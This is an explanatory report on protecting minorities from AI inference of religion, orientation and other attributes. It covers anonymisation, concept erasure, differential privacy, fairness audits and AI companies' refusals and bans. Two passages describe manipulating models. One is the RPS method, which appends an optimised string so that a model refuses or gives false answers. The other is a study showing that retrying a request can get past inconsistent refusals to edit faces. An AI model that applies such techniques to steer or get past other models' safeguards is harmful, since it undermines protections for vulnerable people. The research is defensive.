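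The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring. Outsiders learned about Uyghur detection because Chinese buyers publish calls for bids and companies put their manuals online. A security service that bought a classifier in secret, or trained one on a leaked dating database, would leave no such public record.

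## Rewriting text so that less can be inferred

The usual way to anonymise a text is to delete names, places and dates. This works badly against an LLM, which can still infer personal details from the remaining words. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who walked over to see the "left shark thing" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

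In a test on the comments of 426 Reddit users, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original text, and still inferred 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places, ages and dates with asterisks. Using a model only to paraphrase the comments reduced GPT-4's accuracy even less.

Deleting only some of the clues may achieve nothing. Suppose someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. A tool that removes one of these two facts is half successful by the traditional measure, but the other fact still reveals their age.

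### Adversarial anonymisation

Staab and colleagues' alternative is adversarial anonymisation, which uses an LLM's skill at inference to guide the editing. The user chooses which attributes to hide, and two models take turns:

1. An inference model guesses the attributes from the text and explains which passages led to each guess.
2. An editing model uses these explanations to remove the passages or make them more general, and changes as little else as possible.
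3. The inference model tries again on the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.
4. The loop stops when the inference model can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. Users can also stop it earlier if the text is losing too much of its meaning.

If $t_i$ is the text after $i$ rounds and $A_i$ the set of guesses with their explanations, each round computes:

$$A_i = M_{\text{inf}}(t_i), \qquad t_{i+1} = M_{\text{anon}}(t_i, A_i)$$

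The table shows how this might work for the Edinburgh cyclist from the section on text, who wants to hide the city.

| Version | Text | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Back on the bike after the 2 January bank holiday. The haar was so thick I couldn't see the castle, but at least the buses are empty until August. | Edinburgh, with high confidence. The holiday is Scottish, "haar" is an east-coast word, and Edinburgh has a castle and busy August festivals. |
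| After round 1 | Back on the bike after the New Year holiday. The fog was so thick I couldn't see the castle, but at least the buses are empty until summer. | Perhaps Edinburgh or York. The castle and the summer crowds suggest a city popular with tourists. |
| After round 2 | Back on the bike after the New Year holiday. The fog was so thick I could hardly see the road, but at least the buses are empty at this time of year. | No particular city. |

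The final version still makes its point, but it has lost the details that other people in Edinburgh would have enjoyed.

### How much meaning the protection costs

With GPT-4 in both roles, the accuracy of inference from the Reddit comments fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the explanations, GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of editing than the full method did in two.

Fifty people rated edited versions of invented posts on scales that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1:

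| Method | Readability | Meaning kept | Usable in an online conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Adversarial anonymisation, 1 round | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial anonymisation, 2 rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial anonymisation, 3 rounds | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The texts stayed readable, but each round of rewriting removed some of their meaning. The method was much better at hiding precise facts than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the city in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% for text processed by Microsoft's tool. It could infer the country in 46.1% of cases, compared with 59.2%. Religion and ethnicity, like country, may be harder to hide than city because signs of them can be spread throughout a person's writing.

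Some of the remaining correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 might guess that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, even after the editor has removed every direct sign of her sex. Such guesses are less certain than those based on direct evidence.

Hiding every attribute can also defeat the purpose of a post. Someone who asks a forum how to leave a religion has to mention the religion, but not their city or job. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out what the writer wants to communicate, then removes mainly the clues that don't serve that purpose. In one test it lowered inference accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, about the same as adversarial anonymisation (36.5%), and kept more of the meaning (0.96 against 0.83). In another test it protected people less well than adversarial anonymisation, with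 inference accuracy at 41.0% against 33.4%.

This approach suits people who write under a pseudonym and mainly need to hide who they are. But it can leave the sensitive attribute visible in the text, so it protects them only until someone finds out who owns the account.

### Anonymisers that run on the user's own device

A user who rewrites text with GPT-4 to hide a fact from the public has to send the original to a company, which could leak it or might have to give it to a government. Three newer systems avoid this by using models with about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

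*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method for training a small model to anonymise text using a larger model's output. The researchers first had GPT-4o run adversarial anonymisation on comments by invented people. They used the results to train a small Llama model to rewrite texts, infer attributes and judge how much of the meaning survived. They then trained it on pairs of rewrites to prefer the one that revealed less without being less useful. After this training, the small model can run the whole anonymisation loop on its own. For example, it changed "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", which suggests a programmer, to "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!"

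Small models without such training tend to edit too much, as Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Look Twice before You Leap*. They imagine leaks that aren't there and delete harmless details to fix them. The researchers describe the problem as a price. If $\Delta C_t$ is the usefulness lost in round $t$ and $\Delta P_t$ the fall in inference accuracy, the price of privacy in that round is:

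$$MRS_t = \frac{\Delta C_t}{\Delta P_t}$$

When the leak is imaginary, $\Delta P_t$ is close to zero, so the loss per unit of privacy gained is very large. Duan and colleagues therefore gave the same small model a third role, the arbitrator, which rates how credible each supposed leak is. The editor acts only on the credible ones, and the loop stops when no credible leaks remain.

Without the arbitrator, a small Llama model's rewrites lowered inference accuracy to 19.5% but scored only 3.5 out of 10 for preserving meaning. Adding the arbitrator raised the meaning score to 7.1 and inference accuracy to 21.3%. When checked against human judgments, the arbitrator dismissed about 5% of real leaks when it ran on Llama and 14% when it ran on Qwen, another small model. For someone in danger, one missed leak could matter far more than many unnecessary edits.

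Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, started from SEAL's first stage and replaced the second with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight versions of each text, a frozen copy of the model scores them, and training makes the better versions more likely. The score is:

$$R = 0.9\,r_p + 0.1\,r_u$$

Here $r_p$ is higher when fewer attributes can be inferred from the copy, and with less confidence. $r_u$ measures how readable the copy is, how well it keeps the original's meaning, and whether it is free of invented content. A copy scores −1 if it is too garbled, less than half as long as the original, or more than twice as long. Without the length limits, the model learned to reveal very little by writing almost nothing.

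The table shows the results for all three systems on invented texts, with the meaning scores converted to run from 0 to 1.

| System | Inference accuracy before | After | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, 1 round | 62.5% | 39.1% | 0.83 |
| SEAL, 3 rounds | 62.5% | 26.3% | 0.67 |
| Duan and colleagues' system | 44.4% | 21.3% | 0.71 |
| GRASP, best balance | 62.0% | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 62.0% | 19.5% | 0.42 |

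The three studies used different attackers and judges, so these figures cannot be used to rank the systems. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested SEAL themselves, its best balance between privacy and meaning was almost identical to GRASP's, with an accuracy of 26.2% and a meaning score of 0.60. GRASP's main advantage is that it can hide more if the user accepts a text that has lost over half its meaning.

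Duan and colleagues report that SEAL's texts are nearly unreadable, scoring them 1.5 out of 10 for readability but 9.3 out of 10 for meaning. This odd combination suggests that the two scores were mixed up. Both other studies scored the texts' readability at 0.98 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

All these systems do worse when the clues are in the context rather than stated outright. On a set of such texts, inference accuracy was still 50.5% after three rounds of SEAL and 33.2% with GRASP at its most private. People who hide their faith or orientation mostly write this kind of text, because they avoid stating the fact.

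Like most tests of inference from text, these left out religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, although Duan and colleagues included posts about health. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that covering new attributes would require retraining, and warn users not to treat GRASP's output as guaranteed to be anonymous, particularly when the stakes are high.

### Adding text that makes a model refuse

Yan and colleagues combined two defences. TRACE rewrites the text using a version of adversarial anonymisation that also gives the editor a list of the words that contributed most to the inference. RPS instead adds a short string to the text that makes a model decline to answer questions about the author.

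RPS finds the string by trial and error. It replaces random pieces of a starting string $s$ and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and continue with "cannot" or "apologize". The score it tries to raise is:

$$J(s) = \log p(\text{I}) + \beta \log p(\text{cannot or apologize} \mid \text{I})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the second word. To calculate the score, RPS needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. The researchers could get these from open models but not from closed ones such as GPT-4o, so they could use only TRACE with those. The table shows inference accuracy on invented texts, with GPT-4o as the editor.

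| Model used for inference | No defence | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | Not tested |

The fall from about 50% to below 5% is partly due to the researchers counting refusals as failed inferences. An adversary who gets a refusal can still guess. If the adversary guesses at random after each refusal, accuracy on the three open models is about 14%.

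The open model Qwen2.5 often gave an answer even after starting to refuse. For such models, the researchers instead searched for a string that produces a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, or to 4.4% when combined with TRACE.

An adversary who notices the string can remove it. Yan and colleagues tested this on texts protected by RPS alone, using GPT-4o to filter out anything that looked odd. Accuracy rose from 1.7% to 23.6% on Llama 2 and from 0% to 33.9% on Llama 3.1. They take this as a sign of robustness, because accuracy was still well below its level without any defence. But RPS leaves the user's own words unchanged, so an adversary who deleted the whole string could infer as much as from the original text.

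An adversary may also get around the string by changing models. A string optimised on three Llama models kept accuracy below 7% on two newer ones, but those were also small Llama models. The researchers report no tests of RPS on closed models, and an adversary could choose a model that rarely refuses or have a person read the text. Police who found the string in someone's posts might even take it as a sign that the person has something to hide. Rewriting the text is therefore the more dependable half of the defence.

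### How well people protect themselves

People without such tools have to find and remove the clues themselves. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants were best at noticing when a text revealed its author's location (67% of the time) and worst with occupation (21%). Random answers would have been right 40% of the time.

The researchers then told participants which attribute each text revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that an LLM could no longer infer it. 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal information, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the information with placeholders and 12% when it used more general words. Both Rescriber figures exclude the 22% of texts in which it found nothing to change.

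The participants usually changed the wording and left the clue in place. The researchers looked more closely at 124 of the rewrites:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting details | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Being vague | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites in this sample, so the success rates are too high, and some are based on about a dozen cases. Still, paraphrasing did clearly worse than the other methods.

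One text was about the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented this by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, and by dropping the word "ornate".

The texts were invented, so the participants faced no risk. People in real danger would probably take more care, but they would also have to work out for themselves which attribute a text reveals.

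### Old posts and stronger models

Rewriting protects a text only if it happens before anyone else has a copy. Old posts often survive in archives and screenshots after the author edits or deletes them. Editing an old post can even reveal what the author wanted to hide, if someone compares it with a saved copy. Rewriting tools therefore help most with a new account, as long as nobody can link it to the old one.

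A published text also stays the same while the models that read it improve. Staab and colleagues point out that better models are better at anonymising as well as at inferring, so anonymisation can keep pace with inference, but only for texts that have yet to be published. In 2026, a persecutor can use a better model to read a post that someone anonymised with GPT-4 in 2024. When Staab and colleagues tested their edited texts with weaker models, the results underestimated how much GPT-4 could infer, and tests with GPT-4 may underestimate today's models in the same way.

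This problem arose in one of GRASP's training experiments, which penalised the model only when its frozen copy guessed correctly. The model learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the copy, but a stronger model could still recognise them.

*LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) tested attacks that try to restore the exact words a rewrite removed. Its results suggest that these attacks work better when the rewrite keeps more of the surrounding meaning.

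### False clues

A tool can also replace a real clue with a false one. Duan and colleagues tested such a tool, IncogniText, and found that it lowered inference accuracy to 12.3%, the lowest of any local method they tested. But about two-thirds of its rewritten texts contained invented information.

Text rewritten to mislead a model can still reveal the original information. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, swapped the words that revealed patients' sex in medical case descriptions, for example "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". This misled GPT-4o-mini about the sex of 74% of the patients, and a common type of privacy score ranked the swapped texts as the best protected. But when they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%. False values chosen at random would be harder to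 reverse, because there would be no rule to discover.

False clues can also point to another vulnerable group. An apostate who plants signs of a minority religion might be persecuted for that religion instead. If many people used a tool that chose false religions at random, some would appear to belong to persecuted minorities, and police looking for those minorities could target them. Signs of the majority religion are safer but may be hard to keep up over years of posts.

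Vague wording avoids this danger because it doesn't point to anyone. Yan and colleagues' instructions follow this principle, allowing the editing model to change "my husband" to "my partner" but not to "my wife".

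## What data holders can do: collect less, erase attributes, add noise

Rewriting tools help people control what they publish, but not what a platform, government agency or charity records about them. The organisation that holds those records can collect less data and delete it sooner. It can also remove a sensitive attribute from the numbers its models use, or add random noise to the statistics it publishes. Removing attributes and adding noise change only what the organisation shares, and the original records usually stay on its servers. If someone seizes the whole database, only collecting less and deleting sooner still protect people.

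### Collecting less and deleting sooner

In 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, demanded the names and contact details of Jewish faculty and students at the University of Pennsylvania as part of an investigation into antisemitism there. A judge ordered the university to comply, and the university appealed. The commission dropped its subpoena in July 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). By early October a faculty group had also persuaded an appeals court to vacate the judge's order (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*).

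An organisation cannot hand over records that it never collected or has already deleted. Encrypting the records is not enough, because the organisation can decrypt its own files and a judge can order it to do so. The commission's stated aim was to protect Jews, and there is no sign that it meant to harm anyone on the list, but the Dutch population register also had a harmless purpose before the war. A legal fight like this one is much harder to win against a government that controls its courts.

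Deleting a field labelled "religion" achieves little if other data that reveals a person's religion stays. For a user who goes to a mosque every Friday, an app that keeps phone locations for 30 days holds a record of about four visits, while one that keeps them for ten years holds about 500. An organisation also has to delete backup copies, any scores computed from the data, and copies it gave to partners. When Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, the number of users who disclosed their status on the app fell sharply, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026).

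Some services need sensitive data. A dating app has to know whom its users want to meet, and a clinic has to record who needs HIV drugs. Keeping data for a shorter time also makes recommendations worse and leaves less evidence for investigating fraud or harassment. Research may lose the most. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) credits a 1954 study by Hammond and Horn with the first statistics linking cigarettes to deaths from lung cancer. That study depended on records of who smoked and who later died.

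Deleting data protects people only from the use of data an organisation already holds. A government can order a company to start keeping records, and the company may then have to choose between complying and leaving the country.

### Erasing an attribute from a model's numbers

Models represent a face, a text or a user as a list of numbers called an embedding. Some organisations share embeddings instead of the original photographs or records. Concept erasure changes these numbers so that a classifier can't read a particular attribute from them, while keeping as much other information as possible.

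*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when erasing an attribute from embeddings works against linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an embedding by a weight and add up the results. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than giving everyone the same score if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

The proof that equal averages are enough is short. Let $X$ be the embedding, $Z$ the attribute, and $L$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The penalty has to be convex, which means that the average penalty for several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. For any weights $w$ and constant $b$:

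$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b + w^{\top}X,\, Z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(b + w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\right]$$

If the groups have the same average, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]$ is the same for everyone. The right-hand side then equals the penalty for a constant guess, so the weights do no better than that guess.

Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, and that two of four people have the attribute.

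| Person | Has the attribute | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | No | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| C | Yes | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| D | Yes | (3, −3) | (2, −3) |

Before erasure, the groups' averages are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and anyone can separate the groups by checking whether the first number is above 2. LEACE makes the smallest change that gives both groups the same average, using the formula

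$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In this example, the formula replaces the first number with its average, 2. Both groups then average (2, 0), and a logistic regression trained on the result would give everyone a 50% chance of having the attribute.

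But a non-linear classifier can still identify both members, because their second number is more than 2 away from zero. Even a linear rule can identify one of them, since flagging everyone whose second number is above 2 catches only C. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average penalty over all four people, because a score based on the second number ranks the other member, D, last. A persecutor who wants only a short list could use such a rule.

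When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer infer it, while accuracy at inferring the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers doubted that anyone could prevent every non-linear classifier from inferring an attribute without destroying other information, unless they had detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

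*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a non-linear classifier can recover after LEACE is applied to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four models. The erased attributes were visible ones, such as high cheekbones, that stood in for sensitive ones.

| Classifier trained after erasure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
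| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.86–0.90 |

The first result follows from the theorem, so a company that tests its erasure only this way will always pass. To train the neural network, an attacker has to know the attribute for some people in the data, as police often would.

Erasure also works badly when the attribute is related to the task the data is shared for. In a study of chest X-rays by He and colleagues, the permitted task was detecting a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment and is much more common among patients with a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still infer the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87. The AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Another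 erasure method, which other researchers had proposed for medical embeddings, made the tube easier to infer among these patients than it was without erasure.

### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

Newer methods aim to stop non-linear classifiers too. In the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), keeping fewer dimensions of the embedding makes an attribute harder to recover. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that the best earlier methods it tested still let a classifier infer gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's own method reduced this accuracy to about chance, but sometimes made the embeddings much less useful.

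*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that erases gender while losing less of the other information. It trains one network to turn each embedding into a new list of numbers, and a second to rebuild the original from that list and the person's gender. Because the second network receives the gender separately, the new list doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any remaining link between the two. In a test on biographies embedded by BERT, an older language model, classifiers using the new lists inferred gender correctly about 56% of the time, close to chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was only 56% to 61%.

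Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes the attribute completely if the rebuilding is perfect and no link remains, but training may not meet those conditions. On embeddings from a Llama model, classifiers still inferred gender about 63% of the time when profession accuracy was 81%. The researchers warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection. Untested classifiers might recover more. These studies tested gender and race but not religion or sexual orientation, and their race labels were inferred from dialect.

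All these methods learn what to erase by using data about people whose attribute the holder already knows. A company that wants to hide its users' religion therefore needs a list of some people's religions, though these could be volunteers rather than its own users. Erasure is useful when a holder shares embeddings with outsiders, or when it wants to stop a recommender from using an attribute, as in the experiment that removed political leaning from X's account recommendations. Erasure doesn't protect people from someone who has the original photographs and posts.

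### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the results of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it for an analysis $K$ that includes some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in that one of them contains an extra person's record. The analysis is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$:

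$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

In other words, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection.

Suppose a charity wants to publish how many of its clients in a district are gay. The true number is 30 with a particular client and 29 without him. The charity adds random noise, with each extra unit of error less likely by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If it publishes 31, a reader can't tell whether the client was in the data, because 31 is nearly as likely without him as with him.

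The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is also the highest likelihood ratio any output can provide as evidence that someone's record is in the data. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) applies this limit to a test that wrongly flags 5% of people who are not in the data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the test can detect at most about 8% of the people who are in the data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 the limit is about 14%, and with 3 there is practically no limit.

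Each further analysis weakens the protection, because its $\varepsilon$ adds to the total. Holders therefore have to set a limit on the total and stop answering questions once they reach it. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines for judging the promises made by companies that sell such systems (Near, Darais and colleagues, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*).

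### Why it doesn't stop inference

Dwork uses smoking to explain what differential privacy doesn't protect against. A study shows that smoking causes cancer, and Mary, a smoker, has to pay more for insurance. Her premiums would rise even if she hadn't taken part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Differential privacy hides her participation, but the researchers could protect her from the finding only by suppressing it, and the finding might also persuade her to stop smoking.

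Kifer and colleagues point out that an analyst using differential privacy could still learn which Facebook likes correlate with sexual orientation or religion. Anyone could then use those correlations to infer the sexual orientation or religion of a person whose likes are public, even if that person's data was never in the study.

Differential privacy also protects groups much less than individuals. For a group of $k$ people, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the noise on a single count is at most 3 about 95% of the time. A city block with 30 Japanese Americans would usually appear to have between 27 and 33, which would have been as useful to the US Army in 1942 as the exact count. A real census publishes many tables from one privacy budget, so each number needs more noise, but a dense community would still stand out.

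Some data releases protect each action instead of each person. When Facebook released data on the links people shared, it added enough noise to give 99% of users protection similar to the stronger, per-person kind, while the most active 1% had less. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom Facebook had hired as advisers, call this a compromise and recommend moving to per-person protection.

In all these examples, the holder keeps the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. It can instead have each person's phone add the noise before sending anything. For example, the phone could give the true answer to "Are you gay?" 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1. If 3% of users are gay and police seize the answers, a "yes" raises the chance that a user is gay from 3% to only about 8%. Adding noise on the phone is the main exception to the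 rule that noise doesn't protect people when the holder's data is seized. But it makes statistics much less precise, and a service that needs to know the true answer can't use it.

### The conflict with fairness audits

A company that doesn't know which users are gay can't easily check whether its moderation system wrongly removes their posts more often than other people's. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidelines for AI companies, notes that such checks typically need demographic data, and that collecting this data can cause harm. Organisations may reuse it for other purposes, store it insecurely or put people in the wrong category. Lawmakers face the same conflict, for example over proposed changes to EU rules on using sensitive data to train AI.

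Both concerns are about the same people. A biased system can go on harming a minority unnoticed if nobody audits it, but an audit leaves the company with a list of that minority's members. An auditor who infers membership from names or behaviour still produces a list, though a less accurate one.

Some tests avoid the problem because they need no data about users. Partnership on AI cites a UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people roughly 70% of the time. Researchers can run such a test by writing prompts, without knowing anyone's orientation. But they can't use it to find out how a system treats real users.

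Some fairness audits need data on people's sensitive attributes. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which draws on interviews with people who build such systems, suggests finding ways to audit with coarser data, such as the demographic make-up of a neighbourhood or school. This avoids labelling individuals, but an auditor could miss unfair treatment within a neighbourhood or school.

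Separate custody keeps individual labels but splits each one between two organisations. Suppose 1 means a user belongs to the minority and 0 means they don't. The user's phone splits this value into two random numbers that add up to it, such as 58 and −57, and sends one to the company and the other to an outside auditor. Each organisation adds up its numbers for all the users whose posts the system removed. The sum of the two totals is the number of minority users affected, and neither organisation learns who they are. A government that can seize both sets of numbers can reconstruct every label, so the two organisations should be in different countries.

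Some interviewees in the 2018 study said that in certain sensitive settings, people may not want to reveal such facts even if encryption ensures that only an audit can use them. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether users would accept split custody of this kind.

Encryption and split custody also don't limit what a reader can infer from the published results, as Kifer and colleagues point out. To limit this, an auditor can publish only totals with noise added, but the noise can badly distort results for small groups. If a system wrongly blocked 5 of 20 minority users, noise of up to 3 could make the true rate of 25% look like anything from 10% to 40%. If it wrongly blocked 2,500 of 10,000, the same noise would hardly change the rate. The smallest minorities, whose members may be easiest to single out, are therefore the hardest to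 audit safely.

Where having the attribute is a crime, a company should audit for unfair treatment using invented profiles or volunteers in a safer country, and delete the volunteers' data afterwards. Volunteers abroad may write and behave differently from local users, so the audit will miss some of it. That is usually a smaller risk than keeping a list that the police could seize.

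## Refusals, usage rules and account bans at AI companies

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can refuse to make an inference and cut off the customer who asks for it. A company publishes rules on what customers may do, trains its models to refuse some requests that break those rules, monitors accounts for abuse and bans the users it catches. A model usually has access only to the current conversation, while the company's staff can review everything an account has done.

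### What the rules forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which are the companies' current rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring sensitive attributes | Forbids it for any kind of data | Forbids it for biometric data | Has no explicit rule |
| Surveillance | Forbids monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation | Forbids tracking people without consent, face recognition and building surveillance tools | Forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent |
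| Police work | Requires OpenAI's approval | Forbids using models to decide whom to investigate or arrest | Has no separate rule |
| Exceptions | Approved partners, case by case | Analysis that people have agreed to, journalism and some other uses | Education, science, art, documentary work and large public benefits |

OpenAI has the broadest rule on inference. Anthropic's covers only bodily data such as faces, so it doesn't prohibit a customer from inferring someone's religion from their posts. That customer might still break Anthropic's rules against compiling dossiers or unmasking pseudonymous people in order to harass or surveil them, but those rules depend on the customer's purpose, which is easy to hide. Anthropic's guidance on agents, however, forbids using them to build profiles based on people's protected attributes or sensitive characteristics, whatever the purpose.

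Google forbids using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", which gives little protection in a country where the law doesn't require the police to get consent. An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentioned unfair effects on people related to "sensitive or protected characteristics", but the current version doesn't.

None of the three policies mentions persecution, though all forbid harassment and violence. OpenAI and Anthropic can make exceptions for governments. OpenAI can approve police and intelligence uses, but says these customers must respect its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic can write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. A more hostile government may later replace the one that received the exception, so an exception is safe only if the company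 is willing to withdraw it.

### Training models to refuse

OpenAI described an early version of this defence in its *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (September 2023), a safety report on a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The company trained the model to refuse "ungrounded inferences" about people, meaning conclusions that OpenAI considered unjustified by the user's image or text. In internal tests, the model also refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. OpenAI called its approach to inferences conservative and hoped to relax it in low-risk contexts.

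This definition is mainly about whether an inference is accurate. It would not cover a well-supported inference about someone's religion, even though a correct inference can be as dangerous as a wild guess.

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested how newer models from OpenAI and Google handle sexual orientation. They used 1,002 AI-generated faces because they thought it unethical to experiment on many photographs of real people. They asked each model to edit every face in eight ways, one for each combination of orientation (gay or straight) and race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). They also asked the models to judge people's orientation directly, using a sample of 150 faces. The table shows how often each model refused.

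| Request | OpenAI's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one person's orientation from a photograph | Consistently | Consistently |
| Choose which of two people is more likely to be gay | 91% | 92% |
| Edit an AI-generated face | 24% | 0.06% |
| Edit a real face (100 photographs) | 21% | 3% |

Both models therefore refused to say whether someone looked gay, but usually agreed to edit a photograph to make someone look gay. Such an edit can endanger the person in the photograph even though it reveals nothing about them, because a vigilante could circulate the edited picture as if it were real.

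OpenAI's model also refused inconsistently. When the researchers made the same editing request five times, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied, while Google's model mostly gave the same response each time. The 24% in the table counts only requests that had still failed after five tries. Datta and colleagues don't report whether refusals to compare two people also varied. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, someone who asked five times would have a 38% chance of getting an answer.

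Some refusals also contained part of an answer. One refusal to compare two people still included the remark that the second image had features "often associated with the LGBTQ community". A company that counts such responses as successful refusals will overestimate how well its model protects people.

The researchers then tested whether the models had edited the faces in a consistent way. They trained classifiers to distinguish the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones. If the edits had no consistent pattern, the classifiers would be right about half the time. They were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% when both sets of pictures came from the same instruction. Cropping the pictures to show only the face made little difference.

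These results measure the models' stereotypes and are not evidence that real gay people look different. When the researchers asked for character sketches of the edited faces without mentioning the edits, the models more often gave the "gay" versions jobs in fashion and theatre. Training a model to refuse questions about sexual orientation doesn't remove the stereotypes it would have used to answer them.

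Datta and colleagues ran their main tests in December 2025 and January 2026, on models that are no longer the companies' best. They informally repeated some of the editing requests as late as August 2026 and got similar results, but they would not be surprised if later versions behaved differently. By March 2026, ChatGPT's website was refusing such edits, while Gemini's was not.

Refusals also vary between companies when the data is text, so a user who gets a refusal from one company's model can try another's. In Pipal and colleagues' study of voters' names, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled far fewer voters by race than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

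### Monitoring and bans

Persecutors are rare among a chatbot's users, so finding them involves the same base-rate problem as finding members of a minority. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million users work for persecutors, and an automated filter flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 900 of those 1,000 users and about 100,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts would deserve a ban.

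Companies need to look closely before they ban anyone. Google combines automated systems with human review. OpenAI looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges, because many requests fall into a "gray zone" where they could be either innocent or abusive, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic can warn users or limit their access before it closes an account.

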